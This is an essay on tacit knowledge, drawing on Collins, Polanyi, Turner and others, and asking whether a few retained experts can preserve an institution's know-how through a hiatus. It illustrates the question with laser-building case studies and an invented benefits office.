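# Collective tacit knowledge and whether a few retained experts can preserve an institution's know-how

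## What is tacit knowledge?

An institution that stops doing a job often keeps a few of the people who did it well. For example, a manufacturer closes a production line and retains two of its engineers, or a ministry hands its casework to a contractor and retains a handful of senior officials. Whether the institution can still do the job depends on what the job required people to know and where that knowledge was. Some of it will be in manuals and files. The rest will never have been written down, and some of that may be impossible to write down. Philosophers and sociologists call the unwritten part tacit knowledge.

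A *retained cadre* is a small group of experienced people whom an institution keeps after the rest of a working group has left. A *hiatus* is a period in which people no longer carry out the function themselves. *Group know-how* is what a particular working group can do together, including the members' skills and how they divide those skills among themselves. The question is whether a retained cadre can preserve a group's know-how through a hiatus.

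### Explicit and tacit knowledge

Explicit knowledge is knowledge in words, symbols or diagrams, such as a recipe or a circuit diagram, that a suitable reader can use without meeting its author. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that nobody has made explicit, or that nobody can, so it passes mainly through contact and practice. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie makes a similar distinction in a chapter of *Knowing Machines* written with Graham Spinardi. They say that impersonal means such as documents and computer files are enough to store and transfer explicit knowledge, but not tacit knowledge.

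The distinction has two main philosophical sources. In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, Gilbert Ryle (1945) argued that knowing how to do something does not reduce to knowing facts about it, since a poor chess player could memorise all of a strong player's maxims and still play badly. In *Tacit Knowing*, Michael Polanyi (1962), a physical chemist who became a philosopher, described things people know but cannot put into words, such as how they keep their balance on a bicycle.

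The distinction matters for an institution because explicit and tacit knowledge disappear in different ways. Once a document is widely copied, little short of a social catastrophe will destroy its contents. Tacit knowledge lasts only while people practise it and teach it to newcomers. MacKenzie and Spinardi add that people cannot simply copy a lost skill, because no sufficient set of instructions exists, and that regaining it may be no easier than acquiring it the first time. Their example is flint knapping, the making of stone tools. Some archaeologists believe they have recovered the skill, but they can tell only to a limited extent whether they knap as Palaeolithic people did or have created a new skill.

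Work that looks entirely formal also involves tacit knowledge. *The TEA Set*, by the British sociologist Harry Collins (1974), gives the example of school algebra. A pupil can name the week they were taught to move a term from one side of an equation to the other, but no pupil can name the week they were taught conventions for using symbols, such as that *x* means the same in chalk as in print, or that a capital *X* sometimes means something else. A full list of such conventions would amount to a list of every past use of *x*, and it would still not tell the pupil how to use *x* in the next problem.

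Tacit knowledge includes both what nobody has written down and what nobody can write down. These are very different situations for an institution, since one memo might fix the first. Collins later divided tacit knowledge into three kinds, partly for this reason. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, he points out that all three feel the same to a learner, because each requires spending time with someone who already has the knowledge.

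### The TEA-laser study

Collins's 1974 paper remains the classic demonstration of that need for contact. In the late 1960s many laboratories were trying to get more power from gas lasers by raising the gas pressure. At higher pressures, the electrical discharge that drives the laser tends to collapse into an arc instead of spreading evenly. A Canadian defence laboratory, which Collins calls Origin, solved the problem by using pulses too short for an arc to form and by running the discharge across the laser's axis to keep the voltage manageable. Its transversely excited atmospheric pressure carbon dioxide laser, or TEA laser, first worked in early 1968. Origin announced it in early 1970, after two years of military classification.

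The equipment for the machine cost between £500 and £2,000, and most of that went on mirrors and instruments that any laser laboratory would have. Someone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to, and interviewed the scientists there. He then interviewed scientists at the five North American laboratories from which the technique had reached Britain. The laser suited his study because it was easy to tell when one worked. In an interview for Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins recalled that a working TEA laser produced an infrared beam strong enough to make the laboratory wall smoke.

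Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even counting preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded learned the technique through contact with one that already had a working laser. The paper maps twelve such transfers. Four involved people moving temporarily, for fellowships, student placements or work at the source laboratory, and the other eight relied on visits and telephone calls.

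Authors deliberately left some information out of the documents. A scientist at Origin told Collins that a published article shows that its authors have done something but is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Scientists hosting visitors answered any question truthfully but volunteered nothing. This concealed information well because newcomers did not know what to ask. University laboratories in particular saw one another as competitors.

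Other gaps existed because the experts did not know which features of their own device mattered. One builder admitted to having four mutually contradictory theories of how the laser worked. For one design, the source laboratory supplied equations for the curved shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. One laboratory found the shapes impossible to make, and Collins puts the avoidable loss at perhaps six months and £2,000. Another British laboratory had filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, and an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both lasers worked perfectly well. The laboratory that failed needed someone to tell it how much of the specification it could ignore.

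A visit did not guarantee success either. Builders often failed after returning home, then telephoned or visited again. The hosts did not understand all the relevant factors themselves, so even when they were completely open, a visitor could inspect a working laser closely and still miss something crucial. One British group built what seemed to be an exact copy of a successful laser, could not make it work, and gave up.

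According to a footnote, scientists twice tried to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built a TEA laser, and failed both times. Every laboratory that passed the technique on had a working laser. Two anecdotes are thin evidence, but they suggest that, for an institution choosing whom to retain, a person who supervised the work or kept its files is a poor substitute for a person who did it.

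Collins was careful not to overgeneralize the result. The field was new and experimental, which made it unusually good for showing tacit knowledge, and a laboratory might reinvent the laser without reading anything. The literature was also improving. One later article gave scale drawings, manufacturers' part numbers and instructions for making a special machining tool. An American university laboratory that set out to build a laser from the article first telephoned its authors to ask whether the stated tolerances were correct. After the call, the laboratory decided to make the electrodes out of graphite instead of aluminium.

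### How researchers infer that tacit knowledge is present

Nobody can observe tacit knowledge directly, so researchers infer it in two main ways. They ask experts how they work and find that the experts rely on judgement they cannot reduce to rules, or they look at what happens when other people try to repeat the work from documents alone. MacKenzie and Spinardi used both methods in their study of nuclear weapons design and concluded that the evidence strongly suggested, but did not prove, a significant role for tacit knowledge.

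A laser builder told Collins that success depended on getting the mechanical and electrical arrangements to work together, and called this a black art. Polanyi similarly observed that a medical student may learn the symptoms of a disease from a textbook but be unable to use that knowledge until they have practised at the bedside.

When an expert cannot state a rule, the rule may still exist, and somebody else may find it. Ryle, despite his emphasis on knowing how, held that it is always possible in principle to explain why a skilled performer tends to succeed. Polanyi accepted that studies of movement can identify some of the muscular acts that make up a skill, though he thought such studies always incomplete. Experts can also be wrong about what their skill demands, as in the banister rail example. They also have an interest in saying that their skill cannot be put into rules, since work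 that depends on personal judgement is harder to hand to someone else.

Failed attempts at copying seem to be firmer evidence because they don't depend on anyone's account of their own mind. But a copy can also fail because the builder lacks an ordinary fact, as in Collins's own favourite example. He told Physics Today that a scientist working from a circuit diagram would naturally put the laser's large, heavy capacitor on the bench. The lead from there to the top electrode was then too long, and its inductance (its resistance to rapid changes in current) was too high for the laser to work. A scientist who had visited a successful laboratory would build a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode. Collins offers this as an example of what the transfer of tacit knowledge involves, yet one written sentence telling the builder to keep the lead short would supply the missing knowledge.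 The failures show that the documents of 1971 were incomplete, but they don't show that a complete document was impossible.

Collins has largely come round to this view, and now says that much of what the laser builders knew tacitly was knowledge that people can make explicit, at least a little at a time. He maintains that it was still tacit while it was unwritten, with all the consequences of that for anyone who needed it. That seems right, and it is the part that matters to an institution, because a fact that somebody could have written down is no use once the last person who could have done so has left.

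Thornton (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, objects that in the early days nobody seems to have known that the length of the lead mattered. Builders copied designs that happened to have short leads, and their lasers worked. Thornton asks in what sense this was tacit *knowledge*. Collins replies to puzzles of this sort that knowing something is a matter of being able to do it, so a person who can ride a bicycle knows how to ride one, whether or not they know how they manage it. On either view, a working group can depend on habits whose importance no member has noticed. This is a problem for anyone planning a hiatus, because an exit interview will not reveal those habits.

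Evidence for tacit knowledge is stronger when the same people fail to copy a result on their own and succeed after working with someone who has achieved it. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes such a case. A material's quality factor, or Q, measures how slowly its vibrations die away. For about twenty years a team at Moscow State University had reported values for sapphire of up to 400 million, but groups elsewhere, including at Caltech, Stanford and Glasgow, could not get near that figure. The measurement depended on hanging a small crystal in a loop of thread so that almost none of its energy leaked away. In 1998 physicists from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow, and a member of the Moscow team then spent a week in Glasgow, but neither visit produced a high reading. He returned to Glasgow in the summer of 1999, and after another week of work the group measured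 a high value.

Even here, contact supplied more than skill. After the first exchange, the Glasgow group spent three weeks trying twenty suspensions on a crystal that the Russian visitor had left behind. He then told them that the Moscow notebooks gave that crystal a lower Q than he had said, so part of their failure came from wrong information about the crystal. The visits also gave the group confidence in the Russians, which kept them going through months of poor results. Skill still mattered, because the group soon got a similar result with American-grown sapphire, which rules out the suspicion that only the Russian crystals were special.

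A member of the Glasgow team then repeated the measurement at Stanford, with no Russian present. This suggests that one practised person can carry a difficult technique into a new laboratory, which is encouraging for anyone hoping to preserve know-how through a few people. But the technique was a bench-top measurement, and the person who carried it had learned it only a short time before. The TEA laser was also a small device, and its builders learned from laboratories that were still running theirs. After a long hiatus, a few retained experts would have to teach work they had stopped doing themselves, and often work that one person could never have done alone.

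## How do relational, somatic and collective tacit knowledge differ?

Collins (2010), in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, classifies tacit knowledge by what stops people from making it explicit. Relational tacit knowledge is tacit because of how particular people happen to deal with one another, somatic tacit knowledge because of how human bodies and brains work, and collective tacit knowledge because of the nature of social life. Collins also calls them weak, medium and strong tacit knowledge, according to how hard each is to make explicit.

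Collins defines making knowledge explicit broadly. It can mean giving a longer explanation, building a machine that does the task, or explaining scientifically how the task is done.

### Relational tacit knowledge

People could in principle make relational knowledge explicit, but sometimes they don't because they are protecting a secret. Apprentices in traditional Japanese potteries, for example, have to learn by watching, and people there often describe learning the craft as "stealing the master's secrets".

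In other cases the obstacle is cost. Collins imagines an old warehouseman who could not list where everything is, but who walks straight to the right shelf when shown a broken part. The company could number the racks and compile a catalogue, which would do the same job in a different way, but it may be cheaper to depend on the warehouseman while he is reliable.

People also leave things out by accident. Collins calls it *mismatched saliences* when the knower does not see what the learner lacks. The knower cannot tell the learner everything, because there is no end to what they could say, so they have to guess what the learner already knows. In the sapphire experiments, the Glasgow group hung their crystals on steel piano wire. The Moscow team used a very fine Chinese silk thread, having found by trial and error that other silks gave worse results. The Glasgow physicists understood how much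 the thread and its clamp mattered only after working beside their Russian visitor.

Finally, there are facts whose importance nobody has noticed, such as the length of the lead in the TEA laser. Collins watched a physicist, Bob Harrison, build his first laser. Harrison knew that the leads had to be short, but the laser did not work because what looked short to him was still too long. Once physicists understood the electronics, they could specify a length of eight inches or less. A memo giving that length would have worked where "keep the lead short" would have failed. Office guidance that tells staff to reply "promptly" or to report "significant" changes has the same weakness if only the writer knows what those words mean in practice.

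Collins thinks people can make any single piece of relational knowledge explicit, but never all of it at once, because there will always be some secrets, some bad guesses about what others know, and some facts that nobody has noticed. An institution that has its staff write everything down before a hiatus can therefore save a great deal, but it cannot know when the record is complete.

### Somatic tacit knowledge

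Polanyi's example of balancing on a bicycle is the standard case of somatic knowledge. Polanyi also supplied the rule that cyclists follow without knowing it. A rider who tips to one side should steer towards that side, along a curve whose radius *r* depends on the speed *v* and the angle of imbalance *α*:

*r* ∝ *v*² / *α*

For the same imbalance, a rider going twice as fast needs a curve four times as wide. Beginners can't use this formula because they would fall off before finishing the calculation. Collins points out that on a small asteroid with almost no gravity, the rider would fall slowly enough to look up each correction in a booklet. On Earth, the human brain is too slow to apply the rule in time. A faster machine could follow it, and engineers have built robots that ride bicycles.

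Collins calls this a somatic *limit*, because the instructions exist but human bodies cannot use them. He uses somatic *affordance* for cases where the body can do something because of what it is made of, and other materials cannot easily reproduce it. He compares this to a sieve. Using the sieve is much easier than predicting exactly which stones will fall through, which means accounting for their shapes, their friction and the length and vigour of the shaking.

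Somatic tacit knowledge includes skills of the brain as well as the limbs, so it covers a good deal of office work. Collins can touch-type, but when he tried to write out the keyboard layout from memory, he had no idea where the letters were. He also counts a chess master's ability to recognize a promising position as somatic.

Somatic knowledge belongs to an individual. Collins compares losing it to the wasting of a weightlifter's muscles, which does not depend on what anyone else is doing. If he is right, an institution that can retain only a few people can still preserve a somatic skill by keeping someone who has it and giving them regular practice. Newcomers can then learn it from them through demonstration and their own practice.

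A scientific explanation may be much less useful to those newcomers. In *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, Thornton objects that Collins classifies tasks when he should classify what people know. On Collins's account, a robot that rides a bicycle using Polanyi's formula makes balancing less tacit, although nothing has changed for the human cyclist. Thornton is right that classifying tasks differs from classifying what people know, and an institution has to decide which it cares about. A machine or a catalogue may be enough if the institution only needs the task done, but people still have to learn the task if it wants them to be able to do it.

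### Collective tacit knowledge

Collins argues that Polanyi's bicycle example left out half of what cyclists know, since most of them ride in traffic. To cross a busy junction safely, a cyclist has to catch a driver's eye without provoking the driver. How to do this varies between Amsterdam, Rome and Delhi, and changes over time.

Describing local customs is not enough to teach them. On a visit to China in 2005, Collins saw drivers prepare for a left turn by moving into the far lane of the oncoming traffic, where other drivers made room for them. He concluded that Chinese drivers share responsibility for avoiding collisions, and he had noticed something similar in Italy. But Chinese driving habits would not work in Italy, so a driver who knew only the general principle would not know what to do in either country. A more detailed rule would have the same problem. "Do not walk too close to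 strangers" does not specify how close is too close, which depends on the country, the time of day and how crowded the pavement is.

Collins argues that even a very long list of cases could not replace this judgement. His example adapts the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment about a room in which someone answers questions in Chinese by looking them up in a table. If the questions and answers were in English, with at most 100 characters each, and a keyboard offered about 100 characters, there would be 100²⁰⁰, or 10⁴⁰⁰, possible pairs, far more than the number of particles in the known universe. Even if someone could store them all and pick out the sensible ones, the table would only capture the language at one moment. Answers from a table compiled in the 1940s would sound dated now. Someone could keep updating the table, but that person would then be supplying the social judgement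 it was supposed to replace.

What counts as good English depends on what English speakers as a whole come to accept, so no individual can decide it. In a magazine article quoted by the economics blog Knowledge Problem (2010), Collins writes that an individual can only "borrow" knowledge of this kind. A person shut in a room for a day will still be fluent, but after years in the room their English will be out of date. He therefore calls the individual a "temporary and leaky repository" of collective knowledge.

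For a retained cadre, the difficulty therefore grows with time. Its experts lose no knowledge on the day the group breaks up, but they fall behind later as standards change without them. Keeping the experts together would not necessarily help, because a whole group can drift. Collins cites H. G. Wells's story "The Country of the Blind", in which an isolated community of blind people loses its words for things that only the sighted can perceive. A cadre whose members talked only to one another might similarly drift away from everybody else while still agreeing among themselves.

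A person can sometimes take part in a group without doing its work. Collins uses the term *interactional expertise* for the fluency people gain by talking at length with practitioners. He spent decades among gravitational-wave physicists and passed a test in which he had to answer questions as if he were one of them, though he had made no significant contribution to their experiments. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus objected that a person can learn to talk as surgeons do without understanding surgery, because they still cannot tell one cut from another or judge which is appropriate. Collins replied that people understand murder without having committed one. His test supports the claim that conversation can teach someone to discuss the work as an insider would, but it doesn't show that they could do the work. A retained manager who kept talking to practitioners elsewhere might therefore stay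 up to date with their standards and still be unable to train a successor in the practical skills.

In his reply to reviewers, Collins says that nobody can make collective knowledge explicit "as far as we can foresee", meaning that no series of small steps from present knowledge would get there. He accepts that some genius might find a scientific explanation of social life tomorrow. *The Three Kinds of Tacit Knowledge*, a post on the business blog Commoncog, disagrees with him, but it attributes to him the stronger claim that the task is impossible. Language models now converse fluently, and whether they have collective tacit knowledge is also disputed. An institution planning a hiatus needs to know only whether its own staff can write down their knowledge well enough for a newcomer to use it.

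### The baker and the bread machine

Most skilled work combines all three kinds of tacit knowledge. Collins's best illustration is the home bread machine, which the management scholars Ikujiro Nonaka and Hirotaka Takeuchi had made famous as an example of tacit knowledge becoming explicit. In their account, the machine's developers learned from a master baker that kneading involves twisting and stretching the dough, and built that movement into the machine.

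Collins thinks this covers only the relational part of what the baker knew. Kneading by hand also takes somatic skill, which the machine doesn't need because it has a motor. Much of the rest is collective. A baker has to decide what sort of bread suits which customers, how to adjust for a different brand of flour, and how flawed a loaf can be before it is unacceptable.

The machine makes none of these judgements. Its designers decided how good the bread had to be, and the user chooses from a short menu of sizes and crusts. They also changed some of the work, so that instead of adding salt by eye to suit the taste required, as a baker does, the user fills a measuring cup and levels it off. In Collins's terms, a *polimorphic* action, where the right behaviour depends on the social context, has become a *mimeomorphic* one, where repeating the same behaviour is enough. The machine also relies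 on its surroundings. Collins imagines parachuting it to a community in the Amazon that has never come across packaged yeast or electrical sockets, where it would be useless.

The three kinds of tacit knowledge occur together and feel alike to a learner, so people who have written down one part of a skill easily believe they have captured the whole. Collins's remedy is to separate the relational, somatic and collective parts of each case.

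In *A Clinical Perspective on Tacit Knowledge and Its Varieties*, Henry applies these categories to medicine. He and his colleagues filmed routine visits to the doctor, then showed the recordings to the doctors and patients and interviewed them. Most of the comments were about things people had not noticed at the time, which Henry counts as relational. Some doctors said they adjusted their tone of voice, which patients rarely mentioned. Henry suggests that this may be somatic, since a patient trying to remember symptoms has little attention to spare for tone. One patient said her doctor was much kinder than the previous one, a judgement that draws on collective knowledge of how kind doctors behave. She could easily put that judgement into words, but Henry argues that nobody could write a general formula to predict which doctors patients will find satisfactory.

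### Objections to the relational category

The relational category has attracted the most criticism. Soler and Zwart (2015), in *Collins's Taxonomy of Tacit Knowledge*, question both its definition and its name. Collins chose the word "relational" because whether such knowledge is tacit depends on the relation between the people involved. That describes a secret well, but it fits the laser's lead less well, because even laboratories on good terms had no reason to mention its length before anyone knew that it mattered.

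Soler and Zwart also recommend always saying for whom knowledge is tacit, and when. This helps an institution, where something may be obvious to one team and unknown to another. They add that Collins seems to have no place for individual, intellectual tacit knowledge. An example might be an official's private way of thinking through a difficult case, which is neither secret nor shared with anyone else. Collins could call it somatic, since he counts the brain as part of the body, but it has little in common with balancing on a bicycle.

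Despite these objections, the classification keeps most of its practical use. For each piece of know-how, an institution needs to know whether its staff could write it down, whether one person could keep it up through practice, and whether it depends on staying in touch with a group. Borderline cases may need more than one remedy.

### An invented benefits office

Imagine an office of 200 people that decides claims for disability benefit. The law entitles people to the benefit if, among other things, they cannot reliably cook a simple meal. The staff have manuals but also know many things the manuals leave out. Here are eight of them.

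| What the staff know | Main kind | What would preserve it |
|---|---|---|
| The software rejects claims with two home addresses unless the clerk types the second one in the notes | Relational: nobody thought to mention it | A memo |
| One clinic sends almost the same report for every patient | Relational: staff prefer not to put it in writing | A candid memo, for as long as it remains true |
| The post room puts the claimant's letter on top of the medical report, so officials read it first and make fewer mistakes | Relational: nobody has noticed that the order matters | Keeping the routine, or a memo once someone notices |
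| An archivist can find an old file from a vague description | Somatic, though a catalogue could do the same job | A catalogue |
| Experienced officials can skim a long medical file and stop at the page that does not fit | Somatic: a trained eye | A period of training on old files, then regular practice |
| Interviewers can calm a distressed caller and still get the facts | Somatic control of the voice, and a collective sense of what sounds kind | Training, practice and ordinary social life |
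| Officials broadly agree on when someone can cook "reliably" | Collective | Continued membership |
| Officials know which unusual decisions their managers will support | Mostly collective | Continued membership |

Memos and a catalogue would preserve three of these, at least for a while, and would take very little effort to write. The post room's routine is in more danger. A manager who reorganised the post room could destroy the routine without anyone knowing what had gone wrong, and retaining the best officials would not protect it, because they don't know about it either.

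The word "reliably", like "short" in the laser case, needs defining. The office could issue guidance saying that a person cooks reliably if they can do so safely, in a reasonable time and on most days, but officials would then need to agree on what counts as safe and reasonable. Physicists could settle the meaning of "short" with a figure because the physics stays the same. The office's standard can change after a court ruling or a newspaper story about a harsh refusal, and officials may adjust to one another's decisions without discussing the change. A training course based on past files would teach newcomers the standard officials used when they decided those cases.

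The office could still define "reliably" as on at least five days a week. That rule would be easy to preserve, but it would replace a judgement with a simpler procedure, as the measuring cup did with the baker's pinch of salt. The office would turn down some people it would previously have accepted, and accept others it would have turned down. The institution might think the gain in consistency justified this, but it would not have preserved the original know-how.

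### Whether an office can have collective knowledge of its own

Collins's examples of collective knowledge come from whole societies and large social groups, such as the speakers of a language or a country's drivers. He says little about organisations. He suggests that a book by the management scholar Philippe Baumard can be read as showing that an organisation has knowledge its members draw on but cannot fully express. This suggested reading does not establish that the category applies to an office of 200 people.

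Other writers have made the extension more freely. Commoncog applies the collective category to the carmaker Toyota. Competitors hired experts in Toyota's production system but could not reproduce it, while new employees at Toyota picked it up quickly. One would expect this if the knowledge belonged to the company, but also if the hired experts each knew only part of the system or if their new employers would not let them change enough.

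A better argument for the extension is that the office's standard for "reliably" resembles, in some respects and on a small scale, a living language, which is one of Collins's examples. The right decision depends on context in ways that the guidance does not settle. The standard also changes without any one person deciding to change it, and an official who returned after five years away would probably apply the old one.

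But the officials share much of their collective knowledge with most people in the country, such as their sense of what cooking a meal involves or what sounds kind on the telephone. Closing the office would not destroy that knowledge, and retained officials would keep it up to date by living ordinary lives. They could, however, lose the office's own way of applying the law and their shared sense of which decisions managers will support. Even some of that might survive outside the office, among the judges who hear appeals and the advisers who help people to claim. A hiatus therefore puts at risk only part of the knowledge in Collins's category, though it is the part that helps 200 officials to treat similar claims alike.

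Some critics would drop the word "collective". *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge* (2013) objects that Collins's evidence shows only that people interact, and establishes nothing about a collective. On this view, the officials have similar habits because they have spent years correcting one another. Whether or not a group can literally know something, both this view and Collins's suggest that the officials' judgements will drift once the corrections stop. An institution could test this by giving the same files to officials who still decide claims and to officials who left several years ago, and comparing their decisions.

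## Can a group know how to do something that none of its members can do?

A string quartet can play a piece that none of its members could play alone, but this may be only because the piece needs four pairs of hands. Each player might know the whole score. The harder cases are groups that do something no member fully understands. Collins thinks that some knowledge belongs to the group and its members only draw on it. The social theorist Stephen Turner thinks that there are only individuals, each with their own habits. Collins's view does not imply that a retained cadre must fail, nor does Turner's imply that it can succeed, because the practical reasons for doubting a small cadre hold on both views.

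### Reasons to think that a group can know more than its members

Collins locates knowledge in a society rather than a person, which many people find odd. He replies that the boundary of the skull is not special. A brain is a collection of neurons with gaps between them, and the senses connect each person's neurons to those of other people. Anyone uneasy with the idea of group minds can think of all the people who talk to one another as one very large neural network, whose connections change as social life changes.

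Collins (2016), in *Knowledge and what it says on the tin*, compares societies to tins of paint and people to objects dipped in them. The tins come in very different sizes and some sit inside others, so the same person can be an English speaker, a cricketer and a gravitational-wave physicist. An office of 200 people could therefore count as a tin, though Collins does not discuss one. The paint also wears off, and Collins says that a restaurant run by a newly arrived Italian family will serve really good Italian food for a generation at most. He gives no evidence for that figure, and the restaurant's customers and suppliers presumably push it towards local habits. Retained experts would be under similar pressure if the institution gave them other work.

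The economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter took a related view of firms. *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982) treats routines, the regular ways in which a firm's members work together, as the firm's memory. Firms "remember by doing", in their phrase as given in AcaWiki's summary of the book, *An evolutionary theory of economic change*, because members keep a routine in working order by carrying it out. In a routine for paying invoices, for example, each clerk needs to know what a colleague's initials on the form mean and what to do next, but nobody needs to know the whole sequence.

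Nelson and Winter (1982) compare routines with the skills of individuals in *Skills*, a chapter of the same book. They define a skill as the ability to carry out a smooth sequence of coordinated behaviour that usually works in its normal setting. They quote the psychologists Miller, Galanter and Pribram on a short paragraph describing how to land an aeroplane. A student could memorise the paragraph in a few minutes, and could probably learn each movement separately, but still be unable to land because the movements have to fuse into a single performance. By analogy, a manager could fill every job in a routine with someone able to do it, and the group might still be unable to run the routine together.

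The analogy makes this plausible but does not prove it. Nelson and Winter acknowledge that they chose the aspects of individual behaviour that best introduce their account of organisations. They also hold that an organisation's behaviour is, "in a limited but important sense", reducible to the behaviour of its members, so they do not claim that knowledge exists apart from those members. Their account suggests that what each member knows is useful mainly because of what the others know and do.

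Routines also have a political side. According to AcaWiki, Nelson and Winter describe them as truces that keep the peace inside a firm. If so, people who regrouped after a hiatus might have to settle again who decides what, even if they all knew the work.

The best-known detailed case is in *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), in which the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins described the team that navigated a US Navy ship in and out of harbour. Two sailors, one on each side of the ship, sighted landmarks and telephoned the bearings to a third, who wrote them down. A fourth drew the bearings as lines on a chart, and the lines crossed at the ship's position. The team repeated this every few minutes.

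The division of labour alone does not show that the team knew more than its members. In open water, where there was more time, one trained sailor could do all these jobs in turn. The ship needed a team near land because one person would have been too slow.

A better example came when the ship's gyrocompass failed. The sailors could then measure only the angle between a landmark and the ship's bow, and had to calculate each true bearing:

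true bearing = relative bearing + compass heading + deviation + variation

Deviation corrects for the ship's own magnetism, and variation for the difference between magnetic and true north. If a landmark lay 40° to the right of the bow, the compass heading was 100°, and the corrections were 2° and 14°, the true bearing would be the sum, 156°. The team members shared the arithmetic, at first in no consistent order and with many mistakes. After dozens of attempts, they settled into an efficient way of dividing the work. Hutchins found that they had developed it through small adjustments to one another, without anyone planning it.

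This is good evidence that a group can have a working method that no member designed and perhaps no member could describe. It doesn't show that the method exists anywhere except in the sailors' habits and their equipment. Collins doubts that ship navigation is collective cognition, and thinks it is more a matter of dividing up cognitive labour. His examples depend less on dividing up work than on standards that shift as people deal with one another.

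### Turner's argument that there are only individual habits

In *The Social Theory of Practices*, Turner (1994) asks whether the practices and traditions people supposedly share are real objects or only figures of speech. He set out to contribute to the theory of tradition but ended up arguing against the idea, at least in its standard forms.

Turner's main argument, restated in *Tacitness in Practice Theory* (2013), concerns how tacit knowledge could pass from one person to another. He accepts that something unspoken helps to explain communication, but denies that it has to be the same in each person. Theorists often infer that people share a framework because they could not communicate without one. But for two people to have the same tacit knowledge, one would have to acquire it from the other without error. Learners have access only to what other people say and do, and even explicit communication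 is prone to error. A trainer can correct a learner until the performance looks right, but cannot check that the same thing produces it in both. People who learn from experience probably differ even more, since nobody designs the feedback they get.

Mirror neurons, which fire both when a person makes a movement and when the person sees someone else make it, may help people to imitate one another. Turner argues that they do not solve this problem, because they respond only to what an observer can see or hear, and the result depends on who is observing. Dancers and non-dancers, for example, mirror different things when they watch the same movements. Millions of people watch Tiger Woods swing a golf club, and none of them has copied the swing exactly.

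Turner still has to explain why members of a group behave alike. He says they take part in the same activities, use the same objects and get similar feedback. In Shove, Baeriswyl and Turner, *An Interview with Stephen Turner* (2025), he gives the example of baseball players, who form habits by playing, so nothing needs to pass mysteriously between their minds. He adds that people today lack much of the knowledge their ancestors had because manufacturers have built it into everyday objects.

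This emphasis on objects offers some hope to an institution that has lost most of its staff. Turner notes that American Indians became skilled riders while perhaps taking little from Europe except the horses. A new team with the old office's forms, software and caseload might also develop a workable practice, though not necessarily the old one. But Turner also accepts Polanyi's point that scientific traditions are hard to transplant, and that equipment and a little training are not enough. For the same reason, laboratories hire junior scientists who have used a technique elsewhere. Similarly, many countries copied constitutions from Britain and America but did not get the liberal governments the drafters wanted.

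Neil Gascoigne and Tim Thornton also think that tacit knowledge belongs to persons, but for another reason. In *Tacit Knowledge* (2013), they argue that people can convey it, though only in context and by demonstration. A carpenter who can't describe in general terms how to hold a chisel can hold one and say "like this". An apprentice can learn from those words because both of them can see the chisel. This view avoids a dilemma that Thornton describes in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*. If nobody can express what an expert knows, it is unclear that the expert knows anything, and if somebody can, it is unclear that the knowledge is tacit.

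On their account, one expert can have tacit knowledge and teach it, which is a reason to retain experts. But to teach by demonstration, the expert needs the materials and people the work involves. A retained benefits official needs a real claim file to point to when explaining that this person cannot cook "reliably". To demonstrate how to settle a difficult claim with a medical adviser, the official would need the adviser as well.

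### What remains of each position

Collins thinks individualists are misled because people stay competent for a while on their own, like the fluent speaker shut in a room. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks individuals are self-sufficient, but not to Turner, who holds that people constantly form their habits in response to one another.

By describing a network of brains, Collins also concedes a good deal to Turner, because such a network contains only individual brains and the ways they affect one another. In *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge*, Turner argues that social interaction can explain everything that Collins wants the collective to explain. Collins admits that he has not quite reconciled two claims he makes in his reply to reviewers: that knowledge is "stuff" to be studied apart from human experience, and that only humans know things. Much of the remaining dispute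 seems to be about whether to attribute the knowledge to the network or to the people in it.

Taber (2013), in *Personal or Collective Knowledge*, suggests that if people can detect the social cues that guide their actions, someone could in principle make those cues explicit. If he is right, Collins is too pessimistic about what people can write down. But a written account of today's cues would still go out of date, so it would be of limited help to a retained cadre.

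Turner's argument does count against the idea that every official has learned the same office standard. Two officials with different habits may have agreed on every past claim, yet may disagree about the first claim of a new kind. If the institution retains only one of them, it is left with that person's version of the standard, without the colleagues who used to object to it.

However, the argument does not count against the weaker claim that officials' judgements will drift once they stop correcting one another. Even if only individuals have habits, no single individual may have all the habits a job requires. So a group can do something that none of its members can do, by a method that none of them could explain. An institution can leave open whether the group *knows* how.

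### Distribution, coordination and currency

An institution needs to consider three separate claims:

- **Distribution:** no one holds all the parts of the know-how.
- **Coordination:** people exercise some skills only with one another.
- **Currency:** skill goes stale away from live practice.

Turner can accept all of these claims. People who learn separately acquire different habits, so each may have a different part of what a job requires. A habit formed by responding to one colleague may not work with another. And if feedback keeps people's habits in line, their habits will drift once the feedback stops. Collins can accept the claims too, although his notion of collective tacit knowledge is mainly about staying current.

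If distribution is the only problem, an institution can solve it by choosing carefully whom to keep. Suppose that *k* of an office's *n* staff know something, and the office keeps *c* people at random. The chance that at least one of them knows it is

1 − C(*n* − *k*, *c*) / C(*n*, *c*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* people from *a*. If the invented benefits office kept 10 of its 200 staff at random, it would have about a 66 per cent chance of keeping something that 20 people knew, but only a 5 per cent chance of keeping something that one person knew. Managers who found out who knew what could do much better than this.

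If 30 people each knew something essential that nobody else did, even a carefully chosen cadre of 10 could not cover it all unless the others first wrote down what they knew or taught it to someone who was staying. Managers also cannot select for knowledge they have not noticed, such as the value of the benefits office's post room routine.

A researcher could refute the claim that know-how is distributed among staff by testing them separately and finding that each could do every part of the job. An office that could keep any small group of its staff and lose no abilities would also be strong evidence against the claim. The researcher would have to run the test immediately, because someone who learned a missing part within a month might seem to have known it all along.

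To preserve coordination, an institution would instead need to keep people who already work together. On Hutchins's ship, two sailors who had not worked together might both have been good at arithmetic and still have had to work out how to divide a calculation between them. An institution that kept only one member of a practised pair would lose the other member's half of the arrangement.

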